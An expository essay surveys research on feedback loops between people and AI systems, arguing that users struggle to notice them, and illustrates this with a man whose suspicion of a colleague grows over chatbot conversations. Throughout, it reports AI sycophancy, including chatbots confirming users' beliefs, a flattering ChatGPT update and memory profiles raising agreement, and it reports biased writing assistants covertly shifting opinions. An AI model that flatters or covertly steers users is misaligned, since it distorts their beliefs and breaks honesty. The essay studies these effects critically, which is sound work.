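# Feedback loops between people and AI systems, and why they are hard to notice from inside

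## The loop and the argument that it hides itself

A feedback loop between a person and an AI system exists when each keeps changing what the other does next. The person's beliefs, wishes and habits shape what they ask for and approve of. Those requests and approvals shape the system's output, which then affects the same beliefs, wishes and habits. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in recommender systems, the programs that pick posts, products or routes for a user. The user's choices become training data, and the retrained system influences the next choices. With a chatbot, the loop can form within a single conversation. People inside such a loop may find it hard to notice, and it may get harder as the loop continues, because the loop also changes what they would use to notice it.

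For example, a man might half suspect that a colleague is deliberately keeping him out of meetings. One evening he asks a chatbot about it and mentions two meetings he heard about too late. The reply is sympathetic and includes deliberate exclusion among the possible explanations. A week later he reports a third incident, which he noticed because he was now looking for one, and describes the colleague a little more harshly. The chatbot's next answer starts from that description. By the fifth week he has stopped asking whether the colleague is excluding him and asks what to do about it. A friend who read the replies would not have called any single one bad. The man may be right about the colleague, but if he is wrong, it is hard to identify a conversation in which he could have found out.

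*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar scenario, in which a user repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. The scenario is an illustration, and the paper makes no claim about how often it happens. The one large study of frequency, *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude. It found severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with substantially higher rates where people talked about relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative and gets a simple confirmation. But the study assessed each conversation separately, so it might not flag any of the man's five conversations.

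### What carries the change

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) takes its terms from systems theory, where a reinforcing loop amplifies the effect of an input and a balancing loop dampens it. A loop between a person and an AI system is reinforcing when a change in the person alters the system's output in a way that pushes that change further. The man's loop would be balancing if his growing certainty brought him more innocent explanations. Neither term implies that a loop is good or bad, and a reinforcing loop can move someone towards a true belief or a good habit. Nor does a reinforcing loop have to grow indefinitely. Pagan and colleagues point out that saturation can stabilise it, as when a person is already as certain as they can get.

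They sort loops by the component that a system's decision feeds back into. For chatbots, it helps to ask which of four things carries the change from one round to the next.

The quickest feedback loop runs through the conversation itself. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that because a language model generates each reply from the exchange so far, a belief the chatbot has reinforced becomes part of the context that shapes its next reply. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this loop in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had been through delusional episodes. Their statistical model included influence from chatbot to person, from person to chatbot, and from each party to its own later messages. When they removed the influence from chatbot to person, the model fitted the logs much worse. A delusional message's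 influence on the other party halved in less than one turn, while its influence on the sender's own later messages took about two and a half turns to halve. Influence builds up if the next delusional message arrives before it fades, and otherwise dies away. These results show that the chatbot's messages help to predict what the person writes next, but the study was observational, so strictly it can't establish whether one party's messages caused the other's. It also covered only severe cases, so it can't show how common such loops are.

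Stored memory carries the change across conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave the resulting memory profiles to five models and tested them for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the truth. With a profile, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a stricter measure, which counts agreement only where the user's claim called for correction. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models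 with memory systems than in models that received the earlier chats themselves, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts what to remember.

A slower loop forms when developers train models on users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes an update that made ChatGPT flattering partly to a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is unclear how strongly such training drives the loop in general, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for validating replies in three large sets of human ratings.

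Feedback travels most slowly when AI output becomes training data for later models, either directly or through the writing of people it has influenced. Developers can filter machine-written text out of a training set, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that filtering cannot undo AI's influence on the people who wrote the rest.

A user can act on some of these carriers but not others. The man can open a fresh chat, and he can delete a memory if he knows it exists, but he cannot change the training on his own. His suspicion can also grow without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, stress that an adaptive system collects information through the same interface that delivers its output, so the loop can continue without further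 involvement from its developers.

### Loop gain

Whether a loop enlarges an error depends on its gain, the factor by which the error grows or shrinks in one pass. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the man's estimate of his colleague's ill will is 10 points too high on a 100-point scale. The system returns his error enlarged by 1.3, so its replies suggest a value 13 points too high. He moves 30% of the way from his own view towards that value, which adds 0.9 points. In the same round, contact with outside evidence (a chat in the corridor, an invitation that does arrive) removes 5% of the error he started with, or 0.5 points. He ends the round at 10.4:

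gain = 1 + 0.30 × (1.3 − 1) − 0.05 = 1.04

At that rate the error doubles in about 18 rounds. If outside evidence removes 12% per round, the gain is 1 + 0.09 − 0.12 = 0.97, and the error halves in about 23 rounds. The break-even point is 9%. The chatbot and the man's trust in it are the same in both cases, and only his contact with the rest of the world differs. If he starts to avoid his colleagues as the suspicion grows, an error that was shrinking can start to grow without any change in the software. While the error is doubling, each of the 18 rounds moves him by less than one point.

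Real errors are not single numbers and a real gain would drift, so the sum is only good for showing where the threshold comes from. There is a published model with a threshold of the same kind. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, imagine one AI system and N − 1 users who all estimate an unknown quantity. The system gives each user's belief a weight λ₁ when it learns from them, and each user gives the system's answer a weight λ₂. The users take that answer for independent evidence although it already contains their own views, so they count themselves twice, and the system then learns the result. Their theorem puts the threshold at

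(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

Beliefs converge on the true value if the number of users multiplied by both trust weights is at most 1. Above 1 they do not, even though every user keeps receiving fresh, unbiased measurements. In the simulations at 1.1, every run settled on a false value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. With a single user and a single system, the product of the weights would have to exceed 1, so at least one of them would have to give the other's view more weight than its own.

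The arithmetic about the colleague leaves out the effect of double counting. Even if a system repeated the man's error without enlarging it, he could mistake the repetition for a second opinion and become surer of the error.

### The argument in four steps

The case that such a loop hides itself can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Reinforcing loops between people and AI systems exist, and they can enlarge errors.
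2. A person can notice such a loop in four ways: by recalling how they judged before, by inferring bias from the pattern of replies, by feeling influenced or not in control, or by comparing their view with an outside reference, a source of comparison that the loop does not change.
3. The loop leaves each of these ways weak, or weakens it.
4. So detection must come from outside.

Nearly all the difficulty sits in the third premise, which has to hold for each way of noticing separately.

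The man might first try to detect the drift from memory. He would have to recall in week five how sure he was in week one, and his current opinion of his colleague could affect what he remembers. Because the drift was only half a point at a time, he has no particular evening to remember. A note from the first week would show how sure he was then, but he would be relying on an outside reference.

To infer bias from the replies, he needs some idea of what an unbiased reply would look like, and that idea depends on what he now believes about the colleague. Dohnány and colleagues report that users typically underestimate sycophancy. Li and colleagues note that a user sees the conversation but may not see the stored profile or the objective that guides the replies, so part of the pattern may also be hidden.

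Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a neuroscientist who does not worry about AI feedback on her grant proposals because her mind is "active". Requarth admits to using much the same test, which is whether the feedback feels like influence. But Requarth distinguishes two skills that this test conflates, spotting a bad suggestion and noticing that one's sense of the whole problem has shifted. A person can reject every suggestion and still end up with different questions.

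A loop can weaken even an outside reference, which looks the most robust of the four, if the man stops asking other people or the system comes between him and them. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) describes a participant who sought correction from a source that did not use AI, but the system being criticized supplied the response without the outside critic's knowledge. This single case shows only that such interference can happen.

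It also exposes a tension in the argument. If a loop can spoil comparison with an outside reference, it is unclear why detection from outside should work any better. I think most defenders would have to say that the loop damages the user's access to the reference but not the reference itself. The colleague's calendar still shows who received which invitation, whether or not the man looks at it. The conclusion is therefore narrower than it sounds, because detecting the loop requires a reference that someone fixed beforehand or one that reaches the user without passing through the system. Even then, "must" is too strong if the third premise shows only that the four ways are weak, since a weak check that a person repeats often will sometimes work.

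### Failing to notice and losing the ability

The third premise contains two claims. The weaker is that people in a loop fail to notice it, and the stronger is that they lose an ability to notice it that they used to have. Someone who could never detect a slow drift is evidence for only the weaker claim.

Testing the weaker claim only requires comparing felt influence (how much people say the system affected them) with measured influence (how much it affected them relative to a control group or an earlier baseline). *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this with 278 people and four Amazon products. Participants rated each product from its description, then again after reading an AI summary of the customer reviews and after reading the reviews themselves, with the order of the last two varied. They consistently called the reviews more helpful, but the AI summaries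 sometimes changed their ratings more. Helpfulness is an imperfect measure of felt influence, because a shopper can find a summary useless and still know that it put them off. The evidence is also mixed. In the experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people whose AI adviser used context about them reported feeling more influenced, although they did not rate it as more trustworthy, competent or correct.

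To support the stronger claim, researchers have to test the same people without the system before the loop begins and again after it has run. They also need a comparison group that works without AI throughout, to rule out boredom or harder questions, and they should test people's ability to notice their own drift. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the before-and-after test. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved accuracy by 21% while people were using it. Unaided accuracy after the discussions was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. However, unaided accuracy before the discussions did not change significantly, which fits poorly with a general loss of skill. The study also tested people's ability to spot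 fake news, which is different from noticing their own drift.

### Whether anyone could refute it

This kind of argument may be impossible to disprove. If users who don't notice the loop confirm the argument, and users who do notice it have simply not been in it long enough, then every observation fits the argument.

The suspicion would be fair if users' own reports were the only evidence, but an outside observer can also measure how much a system influenced users and compare that with how much influence they felt. The weaker claim would be doubtful if the people whom a system influenced most also said so. The stronger claim would be doubtful if users judged their own drift as well in the fifth week as in the first, or if a comparison group without AI got worse at judging theirs at the same rate.

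Such comparisons are difficult. Li and colleagues point out that when a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the use may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. They cite a four-week trial in which the conditions that researchers assigned had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, the trial cannot show whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes. A control group also gives only an average effect. To learn how much the chatbot changed this particular man's views, an observer would need a record of what he thought before he first asked. And if AI output has already shaped the people in the control group, the comparison will understate AI's influence.

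Studies that follow the whole cycle would need to record what the system offered, how the user reacted and how the system was then retrained in every round. Pedreschi and colleagues found that the available data on recommender systems typically cover users' choices but not the recommendations that came before them.

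## How a loop enlarges a small error

The first premise of the argument is that reinforcing loops between people and AI systems exist and can enlarge errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. The two main experiments used judgements with a known right answer, so that the researchers could measure an error in percentage points and track how it changed.

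### From three points to eleven

In the first experiment, fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants judged them more sad 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65% of 300 new arrays as more sad, although again only half were.

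A new group of 50 people first did the task alone and called 49.9% of the arrays "more sad". For the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed with them. Their first answers matter more here because they gave them before seeing the network's answer for the same faces. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last, so participants had started to judge new faces the way the network did.

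The first group's error was 3 points from the correct 50%. It grew to 15 points in the network and was 11 points in the new group's last block. That would be a loop gain of about 3.7 for one pass, or about 2 using the new group's average over all six blocks. The error could not keep growing at either rate for long, since it cannot exceed 50 points. The new group's error was, on average, smaller than the network's, so the error grew during the network's training and people adopted only part of the increase.

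On their own, people tended to lose this error. The first group answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first block and 51.9% after that, and the new group's answers also drifted back towards 50% before they worked with the network. Once they started working with it, their answers moved away from 50% again.

### Why training enlarged the error

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy, so they tested this by training it on other labels. When they took the correct labels and switched enough of them to make 53% "more sad", the network's bias was 3 points, the same as in the labels. When they used random labels with the same 3-point bias, the network classified every array as more sad.

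When the labels are random, the faces contain no clue to them, so the network can only exploit the slight excess of "more sad" labels. If it always answers "more sad", it matches 53% of the labels. If it gives that answer for a random 53% of arrays, it matches only 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favours the constant answer. The real participants fell between the two extremes, with 63% of their answers correct. Where the faces were clear, the network could learn the right answer from them. Where people disagreed almost evenly, a slight lean towards "more sad" could lead the network to give that answer every time. A system that gave its answers in proportion to their probability should exaggerate less, because it would preserve the disagreement.

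The network was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people whose answers it learned from, even though it was five times as biased. Anyone choosing between them on accuracy would have picked the network.

### AI advice and human advice

Glickman and Sharot also ran the chain with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied the first group's answers and then judged 54.8% of new arrays to be more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Seeing those participants' answers did not significantly change the judgements of another 50 people.

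The human answers were less biased than the network's, and participants also knew that the answers came from humans. To separate these effects, the researchers ran two more versions in which they misled participants about the source.

| Actual source | What participants believed | "More sad", first block to last | Switched after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
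| Human | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| Human | Human | No significant change (average 51.5%) | 11% |

Both the source of the answers and their label affected how fast the bias grew. The label had a much larger effect than the source on how often people switched their answers. People switched to human answers labelled as AI about as often as they switched to the network's answers. The label's effect could change as people's opinion of AI changes, and it need not be irrational, since a participant who thinks the system is better at the task has a reason to learn from it.

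### What participants noticed

In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen travelled from left to right. They did 30 trials alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and a noisy one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants again answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. With the biased algorithm, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, still far below the algorithm's 25. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In follow-up experiments, people worked with only one of these two algorithms for five blocks, and both effects grew from block to block.

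At the end, the researchers asked participants how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. Participants reported more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one, and about the same from the biased and noisy ones. Yet the biased algorithm's measured influence was no smaller than the accurate one's, so participants had underestimated its harmful effect.

The result has two weaknesses. First, bias and accuracy are different quantities, so whether two influences are equal depends on how one converts them to a common scale. Glickman and Sharot tried two conversions and found no difference with either, but one is imprecise because it divides by a baseline bias that averaged less than a point. Second, the wording of the question is a problem because participants also decided in each trial how much weight the algorithm should get in a joint answer. Someone who had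 those weights in mind would have been reporting on them instead of the drift in their own estimates.

People showed more self-knowledge in a simulated medical task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify tissue samples with advice from a fictitious AI system that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Students who followed the bad advice more often also reported following the system's advice more (a correlation of 0.58). This counts against the claim that people in a loop fail to notice it. However, the advice appeared on the screen beside each sample, which made it fairly easy for students to remember following it, and they have no such reminder when their unaided judgement shifts.

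One group of students received no information about the system's accuracy. On average, they estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. But they could not reliably tell where it failed, and they misclassified 29% of the samples on which it was always wrong.

Vicente and Matute also tested whether the bias lasts after the advice stops, which Glickman and Sharot did not. After learning that the AI was disconnected, the same group got 19% of those samples wrong, compared with 3% for samples with the reverse colour ratio. The bias hardly spread to new samples with equal amounts of both colours, which they classified in the AI's direction 54% of the time. The unaided trials came straight after the aided ones, so the result shows that the bias persisted within one session but gives little evidence about whether it would last for weeks.

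### Images and text

Glickman and Sharot's third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that generates images from text. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at the generated images and then chose again. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% of the time afterward. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

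Experiments with text have had similar results. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased model came to favour the same racial groups as the model. A system can also increase people's confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 participants in which people who saw a model's answers and its stated confidence appeared to become substantially more confident themselves. For the man who suspects his colleague, greater confidence could matter as much as a growing error, because it would give him less reason to check.

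### A loop that nobody closed

None of Glickman and Sharot's experiments ran a full loop. The faces experiment went from people to a network to other people, but the researchers did not retrain the network on the last group's answers, so no participant's error came back to them. The algorithms in the dots experiment followed fixed rules, and nobody retrained Stable Diffusion on participants' choices. The experiments show that training can enlarge an error and that people can absorb the result. We can only infer that the error would keep growing on a second pass, and that inference could be wrong. If people who work with the network start to answer more consistently, their answers contain less noise, and the next network may exaggerate less.

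Simulations can show how each side of a conversation affects the other, but they leave people out. Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini hold 300 conversations of ten turns, with one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. However, some of the personas the researchers assigned to the chatbot reinforced paranoia, so part of the effect was built into the setup.

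Qiu and colleagues simulated a population to study what they call lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. One hundred copies of a small language model played people with opinions on a contested topic, and another copy played an expert authority. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's opinions, and the others updated their views using the summary. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one extreme. As in the paper's formal model, the simulated people counted their own views twice. They received no new evidence from the world. Since the same model played every part, its biases may also explain some of the convergence.

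Qiu and colleagues then looked for traces of such a loop in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. If models learn from users and users from models, the diversity of ideas in users' messages should fall, and fall faster after a switch to a version trained on newer human data. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the date of a switch would suggest that the switch caused it. On the main measure, which covered concepts from morality, politics and religion, the trend bent downward at all three switches the researchers could examine. But over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early and do not know why the drops occurred. A loss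 of diversity also doesn't necessarily mean a larger error, since people can converge on the truth.

The delusional conversations that Mehta and colleagues analysed are closer to a closed loop with real people, because the person and the chatbot responded to each other over long stretches. In their model, the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, so an error can persist even while the person is not reinforcing it.

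Not all studies with several rounds find that errors grow. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises two of them. In networks that repeatedly revised stories, Shiiku and colleagues found that AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups of people and AI systems balanced diversity and creativity better. Gaubert and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that opinions in mixed networks ended up less polarised. People who bring in outside ideas may dampen a loop, as outside evidence does in the loop-gain calculation.

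Sycophantic systems may weaken that protection, which depends on people staying in touch with one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with a total of 3,075 participants. The effect described in the title developed over time.

### Loops that reduce errors

The accurate algorithm in the dots experiment improved people's own estimates in the same way that the biased one distorted them. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* similarly found that simulated AI suggestions strengthened participants' bias when the suggestions fitted gender stereotypes and reversed it when they went against the stereotypes. People may also retain useful lessons after the AI system that introduced them is gone. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation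 and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) tested whether a counterintuitive strategy introduced by an AI system would survive in chains of participants, where each generation learned from the one before.

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, work out when a loop with retraining should improve. A company trains a model on people's decisions, gives it to people as an adviser, and trains the next model on the decisions they make with its help. In each round,

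performance with advice = performance of the model + δ

where δ is what people add to the model's advice or take away from it. If δ is positive, the next model learns from better decisions than the last one made. If it is negative, each model is worse than the one before. The process settles where δ is zero, and there may be several such points, some of them far below the best possible result.

The estimate of δ comes from an experiment in which 1,408 people solved packing puzzles, choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. People advised by a model that reached 72% of the best possible value reached 89% themselves. Those advised by a model at 92% reached about 93%, a gain over the model too small to distinguish from zero. A loop that began with the weaker model should therefore climb and level off at about 92%. People working alone reached 91%, so most of that climb only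 makes up for the weak starting model.

This loop was a projection too, because Sühr and colleagues trained the advisers on optimal solutions and did not retrain them on participants' answers. The projection also assumes that each new model reproduces the previous round's decisions perfectly, which Glickman and Sharot's network did not do. That network turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one while becoming slightly more accurate, so a loop could increase both accuracy and bias.

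Sühr and colleagues could tell whether their projected loop was making answers better or worse because they knew the best solution to every puzzle. A hospital that trains a model on its doctors' diagnoses usually lacks that knowledge. If it scores each new model by agreement with doctors who used the previous one, the score can rise while both the models and the doctors become less accurate. Sühr and colleagues recommend that outside experts confirm the diagnoses, or that someone follow up with the patients, before the diagnoses become training data.

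## Why people misjudge what has influenced them

A person who wants to check for a loop can start by recalling how they used to judge something and asking what changed their judgment. The man who suspects his colleague has to remember that he was unsure in the first week, and work out how much of his present certainty came from the chatbot and how much from the colleague. Psychologists tested both abilities decades before today's AI chatbots, and people often did badly.

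### Explaining one's own judgement

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position had affected it, virtually everyone said no.

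Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people infer the causes of their judgements from general ideas about what influences what, rather than observing those causes directly. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a distressing scene from a novel, but some of them got a version without the description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who were shown the description only afterwards predicted almost the same effect, which suggests that the first group was also relying on general ideas rather than reporting from experience.

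On this account, people are right about an influence when it is easy to notice and they would expect it to matter. Otherwise, they can overestimate it as well as underestimate it. Someone who sees a chatbot as a place to sort out their own thoughts would not expect it to be a cause of those thoughts.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people misjudge influences in everyday life. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper might describe her deliberation accurately and still not know what caused her choice. This distinction may defend introspection against the stocking experiment, but it doesn't help the man much, because he needs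 to know the cause.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who first asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues. One was busing, the policy of transporting children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the researchers put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued against the group's view. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it.

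Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers and reminded them that the researchers would check. Students in a control group recalled theirs accurately. On average, the former supporters of busing remembered having opposed it. None of the students said the discussion had changed their position, and most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought.

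Bem and McConnell found the same pattern in people who wrote an essay against their own view. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write it shifted their opinion towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these people gave their new opinion.

For someone in a loop, this kind of error is worse than forgetting. People who remember their old opinion as identical to today's have no reason to wonder whether it has changed, as they might if they had forgotten it. Both experiments involved one large shift in one session, so they do not show how well people remember a slow drift like the man's.

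### Choices people never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and at most 26% by any measure. Their explanations for the swapped photographs were as confident and detailed as those for their real choices, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

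People can also fail to notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements while leaving the ratings in place. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Participants accepted nearly a third of the reversals even where they had originally chosen the most extreme rating. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals than others.

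It is less clear that these people failed to notice the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on a computer with 41 participants, who chose between colour photographs while a camera measured their pupils. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. After the researchers explained the manipulation, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened, a sign of surprise, at swaps they did not report. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others took the swaps to be part of the experiment. Most of those who never reported a swap said they had knowingly given reasons for a picture they did not choose.

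A second experiment with black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original material, gave a more mixed result. Pupils again widened at unmentioned swaps, but participants later identified only 29% of them. Hall and colleagues had anticipated the objection that people notice swaps but stay silent, so they made it easy to correct an answer and counted any suspicion voiced in the final interview as a detection. Slightly more than half of the reversals still went undetected. Choice blindness therefore probably involves both real failures to notice and reluctance to speak, in proportions that depend on the task.

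### Influences that only affect other people

People more readily believe that others are biased than that they are biased themselves. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues named this the bias blind spot after finding in surveys that people rated themselves less prone to common biases than the average American.

Nisbett and Wilson had found something similar in interviews after an experiment with electric shocks. Some participants had taken a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling, which are also symptoms of being shocked. They tolerated four times as much current as people who hadn't been given this explanation for their symptoms, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Only 3 of the 12 people who had taken the pill said they had done so. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants typically found it interesting and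 thought it probably applied to many people, but not to them. Any one of them may have been right, so the error can only be seen by comparing groups.

One exception to this pattern is a similar experiment on insomnia, in which participants barely believed that the explanation could apply to anyone. This fits the idea that people judge influences by how plausible they sound, and it suggests that self-flattery only partly explains the pattern.

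### Writing with a biased assistant

Experiments with AI writing assistants have measured both how much people's opinions shifted and how much of the shift they noticed. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, secretly instructed to argue for one side, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one 0.19, which psychologists usually call small.

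Most participants agreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those who shared the assistant's view, 34% agreed that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who did not share its view.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because asking earlier might have made people feel committed to their answers. The assistant had shifted these recalled opinions too, by 14% of a standard deviation. As in the busing experiment, participants' own before-and-after comparisons understated the change.

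Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues solved that problem in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), a pair of experiments with 2,582 people. They recorded the opinions of the 1,097 people in the second experiment weeks before the writing task, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). Participants then wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved from their recorded opinion towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not move. Most of those who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and a majority completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

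In the first experiment, on standardised testing in education, participants' opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with those of people who wrote alone. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. They may have felt safe from influence because they had rejected every suggestion, much like the neuroscientist who trusted her active mind.

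It is unclear how the suggestions influenced people's opinions. People may have brought their opinions into line with what they had written or inferred their opinions from it, or the suggestions may have made one side's arguments come to mind more easily. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design the experiments to decide between these explanations. Opinions also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, which counts against the idea that users simply adopt the views in text they have inserted, though the suggestions could still have affected what these people typed themselves.

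### Warnings and disclaimers

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about an AI system's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in participants' views. This suggests that not knowing about the bias doesn't fully explain why people misjudge its influence.

A warning can fail at several points. The person may not believe it, or may believe it but see no bias in the suggestions on the screen. They may see the bias but assume, as the bias blind spot would predict, that it works on other people. Even someone who accepts that the assistant influenced them can't correct for it without knowing by how much. If they remember their new opinion as their old one, they will think no correction is needed. The warning given after writing is informative here, because those participants then knew about the bias and could have discounted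 what they had read.

*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports a comparable result without AI. The researchers altered two identification decisions for each of 119 participants. Warnings led people to detect the changes sooner, but not to detect more of them.

Ignorance is also a poor explanation for what people accept from AI editing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs about political proposals. A model then produced its own version from each writer's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writer could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the model's text only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their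 opinion better.

Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a second study with 669 writers, some saw a pop-up message before editing and again before choosing a version. Depending on the group, it warned of effects writers disliked, mentioned effects they welcomed, or did both. No version of the message significantly changed how often people edited the text or preferred it.

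Röttger and colleagues suggest that writers may knowingly accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. A further study supports this, because reducing the distortion also made people less willing to accept the text. But the disclaimers described what AI tends to do, not what it had done to each writer's paragraph, so writers could have believed them and still thought their own text was fine.

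This study measured how writers came across to others and did not test whether their opinions changed. Its findings still matter for anyone who relies on a written record of their earlier views. If the man asked the chatbot to write up his suspicions in the first week, the note might make him sound surer than he was. In week five, he would then be comparing his present certainty with an exaggerated account of his earlier certainty.

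### Reluctance and fading

The choice blindness results give a reason to doubt the awareness measures in these experiments. If people notice a swapped photograph and say nothing, they might also notice an assistant's influence and deny it, since admitting that software changed one's mind can be embarrassing. The question in Jakesch and colleagues' survey was also broad, because someone could reject "inspired" but accept "changed". Paying people to accurately recall an opinion that researchers had already recorded would help separate forgetting from reluctance. The busing study came close to this by checking the students' answers, and the students still misremembered their earlier opinions.

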